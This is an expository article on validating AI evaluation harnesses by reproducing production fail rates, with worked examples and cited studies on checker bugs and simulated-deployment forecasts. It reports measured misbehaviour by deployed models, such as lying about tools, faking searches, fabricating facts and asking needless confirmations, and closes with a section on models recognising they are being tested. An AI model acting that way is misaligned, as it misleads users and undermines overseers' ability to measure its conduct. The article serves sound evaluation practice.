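# Validating an evaluation harness against deployed behaviour before trusting the changes it reports

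## Harnesses, checkers and production validators

An evaluation harness is software that feeds inputs to an AI model, collects the outputs, scores them and reports the result. Developers use harnesses to decide whether a change to a system is worth shipping. A change whose effect they want to measure is called an intervention, and it may be a reworded prompt, a retrained model or a new output filter. A common way to measure the effect is to compare fail rates. Developers run the unchanged system and record the share of outputs that fail, called the baseline fail rate, then make the change and run the system again.

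Comparing a changed system with the unchanged one is informative only if the harness behaves like the deployed product. A harness may send inputs that users would never send, run the model under different settings, or judge outputs by a rule the product does not apply. Validating a harness means looking for these differences before anyone acts on its results. The unchanged system is the place to start, because the company already runs it and can see how often it fails.

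### From input to reported score

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 open-source harnesses as software. They read the documentation, inspected or ran the code where it was unclear, and derived a five-stage workflow.

In the provisioning stage, a developer installs the harness and gives it the credentials it needs to reach models and datasets. In the specification stage, the developer loads the model or points the harness at a remote one, prepares the test inputs, and supplies the correct answers or sets up a judge to score the outputs. During execution, the harness runs the model on the inputs, usually in one large batch. During assessment, it scores each output and then combines the scores into a total or an average. Reporting turns the result into charts, dashboards or leaderboard entries.

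In the assessment stage, the harness marks each output as a pass or a fail, then calculates the fail rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of outputs. The checker is the part that decides each verdict, and it can be a simple rule, a suite of software tests, a classifier or a language model acting as a judge. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the checker a "grader". The guide also separates the evaluation harness from the "agent harness", the code that lets a model call tools and take actions. The agent harness belongs to the system under test, so changing it is an intervention that leaves the measuring instrument unchanged.

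To find out where harnesses go wrong, Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 bug reports, feature requests and questions from GitHub. They sorted these issues with a language model calibrated against their own labels, and 16,560 concerned running evaluations. Most of those had little to do with scoring. The specification stage accounted for 41.4% of them, many about connecting the harness to outside models and datasets. Algorithmic error, meaning code that runs but computes the wrong result, caused 8.3% of all the issues, but it was the largest single cause in the assessment stage, at 25.9%.

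These errors are hard to see because nothing crashes. In the widely used harness LM Eval, the code for BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, assumed that the answers meaning "unknown" sat at fixed positions in a list. This assumption failed on a dataset with a different distribution of answers, and the harness misclassified more than 8,000 answers without raising an error. Elsewhere, a metric for image segmentation was supposed to divide the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, but it left part of the predicted region out of the denominator, which made the scores too high. A user discovered the bug by comparing the output with an independent implementation. A third bug gave a model near-perfect scores on a whole set of summarisation tasks until somebody checked them against published results.

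The percentages count reports without weighting them by severity, and they come from popular open-source projects, not from the private harnesses that companies build for their own products. They also include only problems that somebody noticed. People notice a failed installation at once, but a plausible wrong score can go unnoticed for months, so 8.3% probably understates how common scoring errors are.

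Zhao and colleagues also found that only 22.8% of the 57 harnesses quantify the uncertainty around a score. The rest give a developer no indication of whether a move in the fail rate from 9% to 8% is more than chance. Only 8.8% can raise an alert when results get worse between runs. Most (91.2%) load a fixed dataset, but only four can sample production traffic, the inputs that real users send. Teams that want to compare their harness with the deployed system therefore usually have to build the connection themselves.

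### What counts as a failure

Many deployed systems include their own checks. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, describes a common arrangement for systems in which a language model must return data that other software can read. The prompt contains a schema that lists the required fields and the limits on each. A validation library tests every reply against the schema, and when a reply fails, the system resends the request with the error message attached. Model vendors now offer modes that force the output into a given structure, but Verma argues that validation is still necessary, partly because those modes cannot enforce some rules, such as a requirement that two fields agree.

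A production validator is a check that the deployed system applies to real outputs. The term also covers checks a team uses to measure failures in logged traffic, such as a classifier run over a sample of conversations.

The harness's checker and the production validator are often separate pieces of code, even if the team intends them to be the same. When the validator rejects a reply, the system tries again, the user waits and the company pays for another call to the model, so people tend to notice if it is too strict. An overly strict checker only raises the failure count, which people may accept as accurate.

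Neither piece of code can establish whether an output was really a failure. That requires a reference standard, a judgement that people agree to treat as correct when testing a checker. The term comes from medicine, where the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. The method must not take into account the result of the test under study. For AI outputs, the reference standard is usually a set of labels from experts who apply a written rule. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

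Human labels are not always the best available method. Verma wrote a program that sorts failed replies into categories, then tested it by labelling some replies by hand. He agreed with the program on 140 of 144 replies when the screen showed its answer, and on 69 of 100 in a fresh sample when the answer was hidden. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, he could not confirm by eye that a piece of text was too long, although the validator had measured it. A program is therefore a better standard than a human reader for checking a character limit, but this finding does not extend to judging whether a reply answers the customer's question. The fall in agreement also fits the FDA's insistence on independence, since a labeller who can see the program's answer may drift towards it.

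Developers often skip the reference standard and compare the checker directly with the production validator, which shows only how far the two agree. The FDA notes, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." For example, if a reply contains every required field in the right format but the model has invented the delivery date, a checker and a validator that examine only the format will both pass it. Verma states that his study covers conformity to the schema, not whether the content is correct. NAAIMES warns that once evaluators decide to automate scoring, they tend to measure what a machine can score easily. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, because it does not show which of the two checks is wrong.

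Agreement between the checker and the production validator is still useful for predicting the fail rate that the production system will record, and for that the checker has to match the validator's mistakes too. A team needs the reference standard to learn how many users received a bad answer.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a company runs an assistant that must return order details as structured data. During the period under study, the production validator rejects 80 of the assistant's 1,000 replies, so the baseline fail rate in production is 8%.

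The developers then run the same 1,000 stored replies through their evaluation harness. This procedure, called a replay, uses stored production inputs or outputs to check whether the harness gives the same result as production. The harness's checker rejects the same 80 replies as the production validator, plus 120 that the validator accepted. In each of those 120, the model had produced valid data but wrapped it in code-block markers, the rows of three backticks that tell a chat window to display text as code. The production software strips the markers before it parses the data. The harness does not, so its parser stops at the first character. The harness therefore reports 200 failures in 1,000 replies, or 20%.

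| | Validator rejects | Validator accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Checker accepts | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The example treats the validator's verdicts as correct, which makes the validator the reference standard. Failing replies are the positive class, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Two rates then describe the checker.

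- The detection rate is the share of real failures that the checker flags. Here it is 80 out of 80, or 100%. Statisticians call it sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the checker flags as failures. Here it is 120 out of 920, or about 13%. It equals one minus the specificity.

Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is about 0.87 in this case. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker with a J of 0 flags good and bad replies at the same rate, so its flags carry no information. If the developers had no grounds for treating the validator as correct, the arithmetic would stay the same, but the FDA would have them report the results as a positive percent agreement of 100% and a negative percent agreement of 87%.

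The harness reports two and a half times the real fail rate, even though these rates don't look alarming, because real failures are scarce. It wrongly flags 13% of the 920 good replies, or about 120, which is more than all 80 bad ones. A developer who opened a flagged reply at random would therefore find nothing wrong with it 60% of the time.

The positive class needs to be stated because papers define it differently. *TinyV* (2025), a study of programs that check answers to mathematical problems, uses "false negative" for a correct answer that the program rejects. If failure is the positive class, the same event is a false positive. The study lists inconsistent formatting and differences in language and notation among the most common causes of these rejections.

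Real data show the same kind of gap. Verma collected 3,997 replies from nine models and found 28.2% invalid under strict parsing. The figure fell to 20.0% when he counted as valid the replies that only needed their code-block markers removed. But his replies were messier than the invented ones. Of the 681 failures with these markers, only 48.0% passed once he removed them. The other 354 also broke a second rule, usually a length limit, which was missing from the original error message. A team that dismissed all 681 failures as a formatting quirk would have overlooked those second faults.

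The size of the gap also depended on the model. Changing the rule lowered the fail rate from 66.1% to 44.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 21.4% to 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the markers, so its rate was the same under both rules. A checker has differential error when its error rates differ between the systems or conditions being compared.

A strict format rule can dominate a score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern-matching rule failed to extract an answer from a model's reply. On a set of easy science questions, the rule failed on 98.7% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and on 0.0% of replies from the 9-billion-parameter version. The small model may well have known less, but a score based on this rule could hardly measure the difference. Code-block markers also cause trouble outside evaluation. According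 to *LatentMD* (2026), users of tools from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have reported faults with nested code blocks, where an inner block closes the outer one too early and the remaining text appears outside it.

Rules can also differ in substance. Verma retested 178 stored replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 against a schema with looser length limits, and the number of failures fell from 28 to 10.

No harness will match production exactly, so developers have to decide the largest gap they will accept as agreement. This is the equivalence margin, and they should set it before they run the comparison, when they do not yet know which margin would give the result they want. In the invented example the gap is 12 percentage points, so the harness fails with a margin of two points. Developers can then find the step missing from the harness's parser by examining the 120 extra rejections.

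## Why the baseline must be reproduced first

Developers cannot directly check the fail rate that a harness reports for a changed system, because that system has never run in production. The unchanged system has run in production, so its deployed behaviour gives them something to check the harness against. The argument for doing this check first has three premises.

1. The effect of an intervention is the difference between two fail rates, one from before the change and one from after it, so an error in either rate can distort the effect.
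2. The unchanged system is the one condition for which the company already has an answer from production.
3. If a harness gives the wrong answer where developers can check it, they have no reason to trust the answers they cannot check.

Developers should run the unchanged system through the harness, compare its failure rate with the one in production, and explain any gap before they read results for a changed system.

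Some notation shows how much this check covers. Call the production fail rates before and after a change p₀ and p₁, and the rates that the harness reports h₀ and h₁. The true effect is p₁ − p₀ and the reported effect is h₁ − h₀. The error in the reported effect is then

(h₁ − p₁) − (h₀ − p₀).

Reproducing the baseline measures the harness's error on the unchanged system, h₀ − p₀, but the harness's error on the changed system, h₁ − p₁, stays unknown until the change ships.

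The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a harness can be wrong about both rates and still right about the difference between them if the error is the same in each. But nobody has measured the error on the changed system. Until developers know what causes the error on the unchanged system, they can only guess that the two errors are the same.

Engineers who simulate factories and supply chains work in the same order. *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models* (Law, 2022) advises them to model the existing system, compare the output with real records, and only then alter the model to represent the proposed system. In one of Law's examples, a US Air Force test agency wanted to know how new logistics policies would affect the share of time that a group of bombers was available to fly. The analysts first simulated a past nine-month period under the existing policy. Real availability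 had been 0.9 and the model gave 0.873. The Air Force accepted the difference because 0.873 would still have left enough bombers for its missions.

Epidemiologists have a similar practice called benchmarking. Medical records show what happened to patients who received a treatment, but those patients may differ from untreated ones in ways that a randomised trial would have evened out. In *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them to Address Questions*, Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022) used Swedish records to study the removal of blood clots by suction after a severe type of heart attack. A trial had already found that the procedure made no difference to the risk of death or another heart attack within a year. The researchers checked that their analysis gave the same result, then extended it to three years and to patient groups that the trial had underrepresented.

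### Two interventions on the order assistant

In the order-assistant example, the production validator rejects 80 of 1,000 replies, and the harness rejects the same 80 plus 120 valid replies wrapped in code-block markers. Suppose the developers never compare the two figures, leave the parser unchanged, and test two interventions on 1,000 replies each.

Intervention A adds a line to the prompt asking for plain data without markers. It removes 110 of the 120 harmless wrappers and none of the real failures. The harness now rejects 90 replies (80 real failures and 10 harmless wrappers), so its fail rate drops from 20% to 9%, while the production rate stays at 8%.

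Intervention B is a new model that makes fewer mistakes but uses the markers more often. It halves the real failures to 40 and raises the wrapped valid replies to 180. The harness rejects 40 + 180 = 220 replies, so its fail rate rises to 22%, while the production fail rate falls to 4%.

| | Real failures | Valid replies in markers | Harness fail rate | Production fail rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
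| Unchanged system | 80 | 120 | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Intervention A | 80 | 10 | 9% | 8% | 1 point |
| Intervention B | 40 | 180 | 22% | 4% | 18 points |

A team that relies on the harness will ship A, which does not reduce real failures, and reject B, which would have halved them. Neither result looks suspicious, because prompt changes sometimes cut failures by half and new models are sometimes slightly worse.

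The timing of the comparison also matters. If the team first compares the harness with production after adopting A, it will find fail rates of 9% and 8% respectively. It may then conclude that the harness is sound and that A cut the fail rate by 11 points. The harness's current fail rate is nearly right, but the reported effect is wrong because the old baseline was wrong.

A comparison on the unchanged system would have led the developers to the parser. Once the parser strips the markers, the harness gives 8% for A and 4% for B. They have to repair the cause, because subtracting 12 points from every harness result would make the baseline match exactly but give A a fail rate of −3%.

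### What a match establishes

When the rates match, the harness and production agree on the total for the current system and traffic, but that total can include errors that offset each other. If the assistant failed on 80 of 1,000 replies, a checker that missed 40 of those failures and wrongly rejected 40 good replies would still report the correct rate of 8%. An intervention that removed the cause of the false alarms would then seem to halve the fail rate.

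When a harness replays stored outputs, developers can guard against offsetting errors by comparing the verdicts reply by reply. They cannot do this when the harness generates new replies, although errors can offset each other there too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI study that took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a model write the next reply. The researchers then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate in production. The test environment and the use of conversations with an earlier model both introduced errors, which sometimes pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled.

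Matching the unchanged system is also weak evidence that the harness will be accurate on a very different one. Law writes that the more the existing and proposed systems have in common, the more confidence the comparison justifies. He adds that no method can fully validate a model of a proposed system, since anyone who had such a method might not need the model. Rewording a prompt leaves most of an AI system unchanged, so a match justifies more confidence there than for a new model with new tools, which may produce outputs unlike any the checker has handled.

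A company that has already shipped changes can run a harder test by checking whether the harness would have predicted the effect of one of them. A harness that passes has correctly predicted at least one difference. Williams and colleagues ran this test with previous releases in the GPT-5 series. The Swedish study was also a harder test, since the known answer was the effect of a treatment and not just a baseline rate.

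People who already know the answer are tempted to adjust their analysis until it agrees. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* (2024) recommends that investigators complete their analysis before the trial's findings come out, to make sure this hasn't happened. Developers usually know the production fail rate before they build the harness, but they can get nearly the same protection by finalizing the harness on one week's traffic and testing it on a later week's.

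If the rates do not match, the fault may lie outside the harness. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* (2023) warns that the results of trials and observational studies are often hard to compare, for instance because they measure outcomes differently. Law describes a simulation of a paper-pulp plant that matched the real throughput to within about 1% but was off by 11% on the use of the second machine. The machine's operator had not been following company policy. A team that cannot reproduce its baseline may likewise find that production is running an older prompt than everyone thought. *Trastuzumab in early curative breast cancer* (2025) notes that a failed benchmark is still useful because it helps show what the data cannot answer.

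### A runner that did not stop

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) applied the baseline rule in *Human Interventions as Labels*, a study of small AI agents at the University of Pisa. The agents tended to ask clarifying questions when the request was already clear. In each test episode, a model receives a list of three items and a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and must reply with either an action on one item or a question. A rule-based program, given the item the request refers to, checks whether the reply is a failure. An independent human annotator agreed closely with the program, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

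Four of the five model families in the study asked needless questions on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%. The researchers tried to reduce these rates by altering the models' internal activations as they ran, and by retraining some of their weights on corrected replies. They scored each retrained model, which they call an edited model, by comparing its results with the unedited model's on new episodes.

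The researchers required the evaluation harness to reproduce the unedited model's behaviour from the earlier data-collection stage before they read any result for an edited model. The harness failed this check on OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. A chat model produces a special marker when it finishes its turn, and the software running it should stop there. The researchers' episode runner kept going, so the label for the next speaker was attached to the reply. "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user", which the harness misread. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and every edit look better by comparison.

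The researchers fixed the runner and added tests to stop the bug from returning. They also disclose that they investigated it knowing it had favoured their own method. People have little incentive to look for errors that improve their results, which is a good reason to run the comparison every time and not only when a number looks wrong. In this study the comparison was still a manual audit, and the software did not prevent anyone from reading the edited results first.

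After the repair, the rates of needless questions were within 8 percentage points of the earlier rates in all 13 evaluations, three for each of four model families and one for a fifth, gemma. How small the gap must be depends on the decision. Eight points matter little when a model asks needlessly 88% of the time and an edit has to cut interventions by at least half to pass. But Phi-4 asked needlessly 36% of the time, so 8 points are more than a fifth of its rate. Phi-4's results were also the least stable. In three complete runs, one of its edits reduced the simulated burden on a supervisor by 28%, 49.5% and 72%, against a pass mark of 50%.

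Results from the repaired harness also contradicted one of the researchers' predictions. They had expected OLMo-3 to do well when they retrained only the layers they had linked to the decision to ask, and badly when they retrained every layer. Instead, retraining only the linked layers cut the number of legitimate questions from 94 to 79 and failed, while retraining every layer left the number at 94 and passed.

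An appendix lists five bugs in the harness, and the baseline comparison exposed only one of them.

| Bug | How the researchers found it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Software for reading OLMo-3's activations left a weight unfilled, so different prompts gave identical readings | A test that different prompts must give different readings | Would have produced a false conclusion |
| The runner did not stop at OLMo-3's end-of-turn marker | Comparison of the unedited model with its earlier behaviour | Would have produced a false conclusion |
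| A tool for analysing activations received values in the wrong form | An audit after a suspiciously large error | Effect on later results never measured |
| A model stayed on the slower main processor | A check when the model loaded | Performance only |
| The unedited model stayed in graphics memory while the edited one ran | An out-of-memory crash | Performance only |

The first bug affected measurements inside the model, which a comparison of fail rates does not test. Finding the third bug depended a lot on luck. The error that raised suspicion barely changed after the fix, from 8.65 to 8.58, because the error measure was unsuited to the experiment. Somebody found the real fault only by reading through the code's assumptions.

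All 13 comparisons used the models' earlier behaviour in the same laboratory setting as the reference, not a live deployment. Zavattari and colleagues describe the environment as a deliberately small testbed and do not claim that their results apply to real agents. A match with that reference shows that two parts of one project agree, but both can contain the same mistake.

The first failure the researchers chose to study is a good example. In 45% to 67% of episodes across three models, the agent asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again instead of acting. The researchers discovered that the second prompt left out the agent's earlier question. When they included it, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they retested. Two laboratory runs with the same incomplete prompt could have produced the same false rate, but a comparison with a deployed agent that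 kept its conversation history could have exposed the error.

Repeated questions later returned for a different reason. After the researchers retrained all the layers of the Qwen model, it repeated a question in 9 to 15 of every 100 episodes, even though it could now see that it had already asked. A developer who knew only the failure rate could not have told whether to fix the prompt or the model.

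### When there is no production baseline

A new product has no production fail rate to reproduce, so the second premise does not hold for it. Law accepts that teams in this position have to rely on weaker tests. He advises them to write down every assumption behind the model and review the document point by point with people who know the subject, which he thinks may be the most important technique for a system that does not yet exist. He also recommends varying the uncertain inputs. If experts estimate a probability at 0.75, the analyst can rerun the simulation with 0.70 and 0.80 to see whether the result changes. The developers of a new assistant could do the same with the share of users they expect to write in a second language.

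A team could also compare its harness with another one it already trusts. Law describes a US defence supply centre whose old ordering model came within 3% of the real value of a year's orders. The centre then tested a new model against the old one, and the two differed by less than 6%. This gave it reasonable confidence in the new model, though Law notes that the two models could share an error.

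Many new releases have a predecessor. Williams and colleagues simulated the period before each model's release, so they used conversations from the previous deployment. Before a launch, a developer can rerun the outgoing model on its own users' messages and compare the results with its record in deployment. OpenAI ran this kind of check on its internal coding agents. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use, and the researchers used the same method to make predictions for GPT-5.5. They caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden jump in model capabilities.

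Where nothing comparable exists, a limited release to a small group of users can supply the first real fail rate. Before then, developers can use the harness to find and fix faults, but they have much less basis for using it to forecast how often users will encounter them.

### When evaluators cannot see production data

Williams and colleagues note that only AI developers have access to their private production data. Academics and outside auditors therefore usually cannot reproduce a deployed fail rate. They can still check whether their harness reproduces a published result for the unchanged model.

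In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines in seven well-known papers claiming that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, had improved models' reasoning. One paper reported that even random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points. Chandak and colleagues compared the models' starting scores in these papers with official figures and an independent evaluation. Most of the papers had significantly understated the starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was lower than the original model's score under a proper evaluation.

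The likely causes were ordinary features of a harness, such as the prompt format, the answer extraction method, the randomness setting and the limit on reply length. Training may have taught a model to cope with an awkward format, much as intervention A removed the wrappers. Chandak and colleagues concluded that the size of the improvement was unclear, and a comparison of baselines cannot show more than that. They also acknowledged that some comparisons were not entirely fair, because the official Qwen figures came from prompts with worked examples.

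Understated baselines also occur outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers under-reported the performance of the standard methods.

Reproducing a published score shows that an evaluator can run the model properly, but not how often the deployed product fails. Public chat data can provide part of that information, but otherwise the developer has to compare test results with deployed behaviour and publish the comparison. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish their forecasts of failure rates, and later the actual rates, in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's measurements. An evaluator without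 such figures can report how a model performed under stated test conditions, but should not present the result as a deployed failure rate.

### When the inputs are meant to be unusual

Stress tests deliberately use difficult, dangerous or hostile inputs, so their failure rates should be higher than those in production. Forcing the rates to match would ruin the tests.

These tests are necessary because ordinary traffic rarely contains the worst cases. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. The case for reproducing the baseline therefore applies to harnesses whose results developers intend to read as deployed fail rates or changes in those rates.

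Most stress tests also share software with other evaluations, and developers can check those parts on ordinary traffic before adding difficult prompts. A parser that stops at a code-block marker will do so whether the user is friendly or hostile. But success on ordinary traffic does not show that the checker can judge strange outputs correctly. To test that, developers need a reference standard that covers such outputs.

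Changes in stress-test scores can also be a poor guide to changes in production. OpenAI has a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues looked at types of forbidden content whose rate in production had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Scores on the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, while simulated deployment predicted it 92% of the time.

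## Differences in inputs, sampling and tools

A checker scores only the replies it receives, so a harness that produces different replies from the deployed system will report the wrong fail rate even when the checker makes no mistakes.

Suppose the developers of the order assistant have repaired their parser, so the checker and the production validator now agree on every reply. In production, 90% of requests are about single-item orders, and the assistant fails on 5% of these. The other 10% are about multi-item orders, and it fails on 35% of these. The production fail rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8%. But the developers wrote their own test requests and made half of them about multi-item orders, which seemed more likely to reveal faults. Their harness reports 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20%, the same wrong figure that the faulty parser gave.

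The developers then find a change that halves the failures on orders with several items. The fail rate drops by 8.75 percentage points in the harness but by only 1.75 points in production, so the improvement is real but a fifth as large as the harness measured.

Any fail rate is an average of this kind:

p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each w is the share of requests of one kind, and the matching f is how often the system fails on that kind. Unrepresentative inputs give the wrong weights. Several other differences between harness and production change how often the system fails on the same request:

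- The harness may use an old version of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.
- Sampling settings control how randomly a model picks each next word. A harness that always takes the likeliest word will miss failures that begin with a less likely one.
- Production software may trim or repair a reply before anyone sees it, as it did with the code-block markers.
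- Tools may return different results. If no order in the test database is late, the assistant never has to explain a delay.
- The model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

### How OpenAI simulated a deployment

Williams and colleagues measured the combined effect of differences in inputs, sampling and tools in ChatGPT. They applied the same checkers to simulated and real replies, so most of the gap between the simulated and real rates must come from the inputs and the environment.

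1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in use. Keep each conversation up to that message, which gives a "prefix", and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply in an environment built to resemble production.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a checker for each kind, and use its fail rate on the simulated replies as the forecast for deployment.
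5. After release, run the same checkers on real traffic. Find out whether the audit missed a new kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close the forecast came.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 came from a two-week period shortly after the release of GPT-5.4. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, the API, the Codex coding tool and every conversation with an attached file, so the results provide little evidence of how the models handle uploaded documents.

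They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm, and the other nine mostly concern misleading conduct, such as claiming to work on a task in the background. GPT-5 Thinking acted as the checker and labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

### The GPT-5.4 forecast

The researchers compared forecasts with production rates for the three releases after GPT-5. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

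Some of the forecasts were very good and others were far off. The rates below are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
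| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low. A developer comparing that forecast with GPT-5.2's production rate would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but the rate more than tripled.

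Across all three releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast that every rate would stay the same would probably also correlate well, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others.

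The researchers tested the simulation against that forecast of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the results. If K of N replies failed and the forecast was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. They took the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each category and averaged the differences. If neither forecast were really better, each difference could just as easily have pointed the other way, so they recalculated the average for every possible combination of signs. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real data did (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, which gives no support to the claim that it beats a forecast of no change.

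This average depends heavily on a few common failures. The simulation fell further behind on fabricated facts alone than it did overall, so it would have had the better average without that one category out of 20. That doesn't justify dropping the category after seeing the result.

The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a constant bias in their simulation, which makes it less accurate than the no-change forecast when rates change little. They argue that large changes matter most for release decisions. But a developer learns which rates changed that much only after release, and so cannot know beforehand which of the simulation's forecasts are in the more reliable group.

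The other rival forecast was based on OpenAI's challenging prompts. For each category, the researchers used earlier models to relate scores on those prompts to production rates, then applied the relationship to GPT-5.4. The simulation's forecast was better in 6 of the 9 categories where they could do this (p = 0.047).

The researchers found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, and both had favoured the simulation. One was a coding error that weakened the challenging-prompts forecast. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made a forecast of no change look much worse than it was. Before the corrections, the simulation's p-values were 0.006 against the challenging prompts and 0.20 against no change. The researchers say readers should not treat the corrected result of 0.047 as confirmatory. The predictions they registered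 before release, which were the only ones that could have informed a decision to launch, did worse against the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

The comparison of directions in the previous section also rests on few cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses came from extremism, where every model scored zero failures, so the prompts could not indicate a direction.

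### Separating input error from environment error

A forecast can miss because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulated environment does not behave like production. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these causes by running it in the simulation on prefixes from its own conversations. That gave them three fail rates for the same model:

- A, when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation (the forecast);
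- B, when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own conversations in the simulation;
- C, when GPT-5.4 answers real users in production.

B and C use the same model and the same source of inputs, so a gap between them is environment error. A and B use the same model and the same environment, so a gap between them is input error. The total error is the product of the two:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C).

In an invented example, C is 100 failures per 100,000 replies, B is 50 and A is 80. The environment halves the rate and the old inputs raise it by 60%, so the forecast is only 20% too low. A team that saw only A and C might not fix the environment. If it then switched to more recent inputs, the forecast would get worse, falling to 50.

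In the real data, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their sampling pipeline, the software that generates replies from the model, differed from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, but the 2.5 figure comes from the decomposition, not from a second forecast with the repaired pipeline.

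The harassment estimates show why developers should compare B and C for the outgoing model before they launch a new one. The simulation estimated a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, when the real rate was 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rate was 63.4. Checking the older model first would have revealed that the simulation understated its harassment rate by about a third.

Comparing simulated and real rates for one model does not supply a correction factor for the next. For sexual content, the simulation overstated GPT-5.2's rate (100.3 simulated, 88.7 real) and understated GPT-5.4's (92.1 simulated, 110.2 real), so it showed a fall between the two models when the real rate rose. Scaling down the GPT-5.4 forecast to correct for the earlier overstatement would have increased the error.

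Input error was smaller, though production traffic also changes over time. The researchers found that weekly fail rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted system prompts during those periods, so the variation does not come from users alone. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent traffic might have worked better. A baseline fail rate also needs a date, because last month's rate may no longer be accurate.

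### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation inputs often look artificial, and a model that notices this may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work, without saying where they came from, and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real production conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated production conversations.

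The traditional set included coding tasks, mathematics competitions and tests designed to tempt a model into cheating or scheming. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

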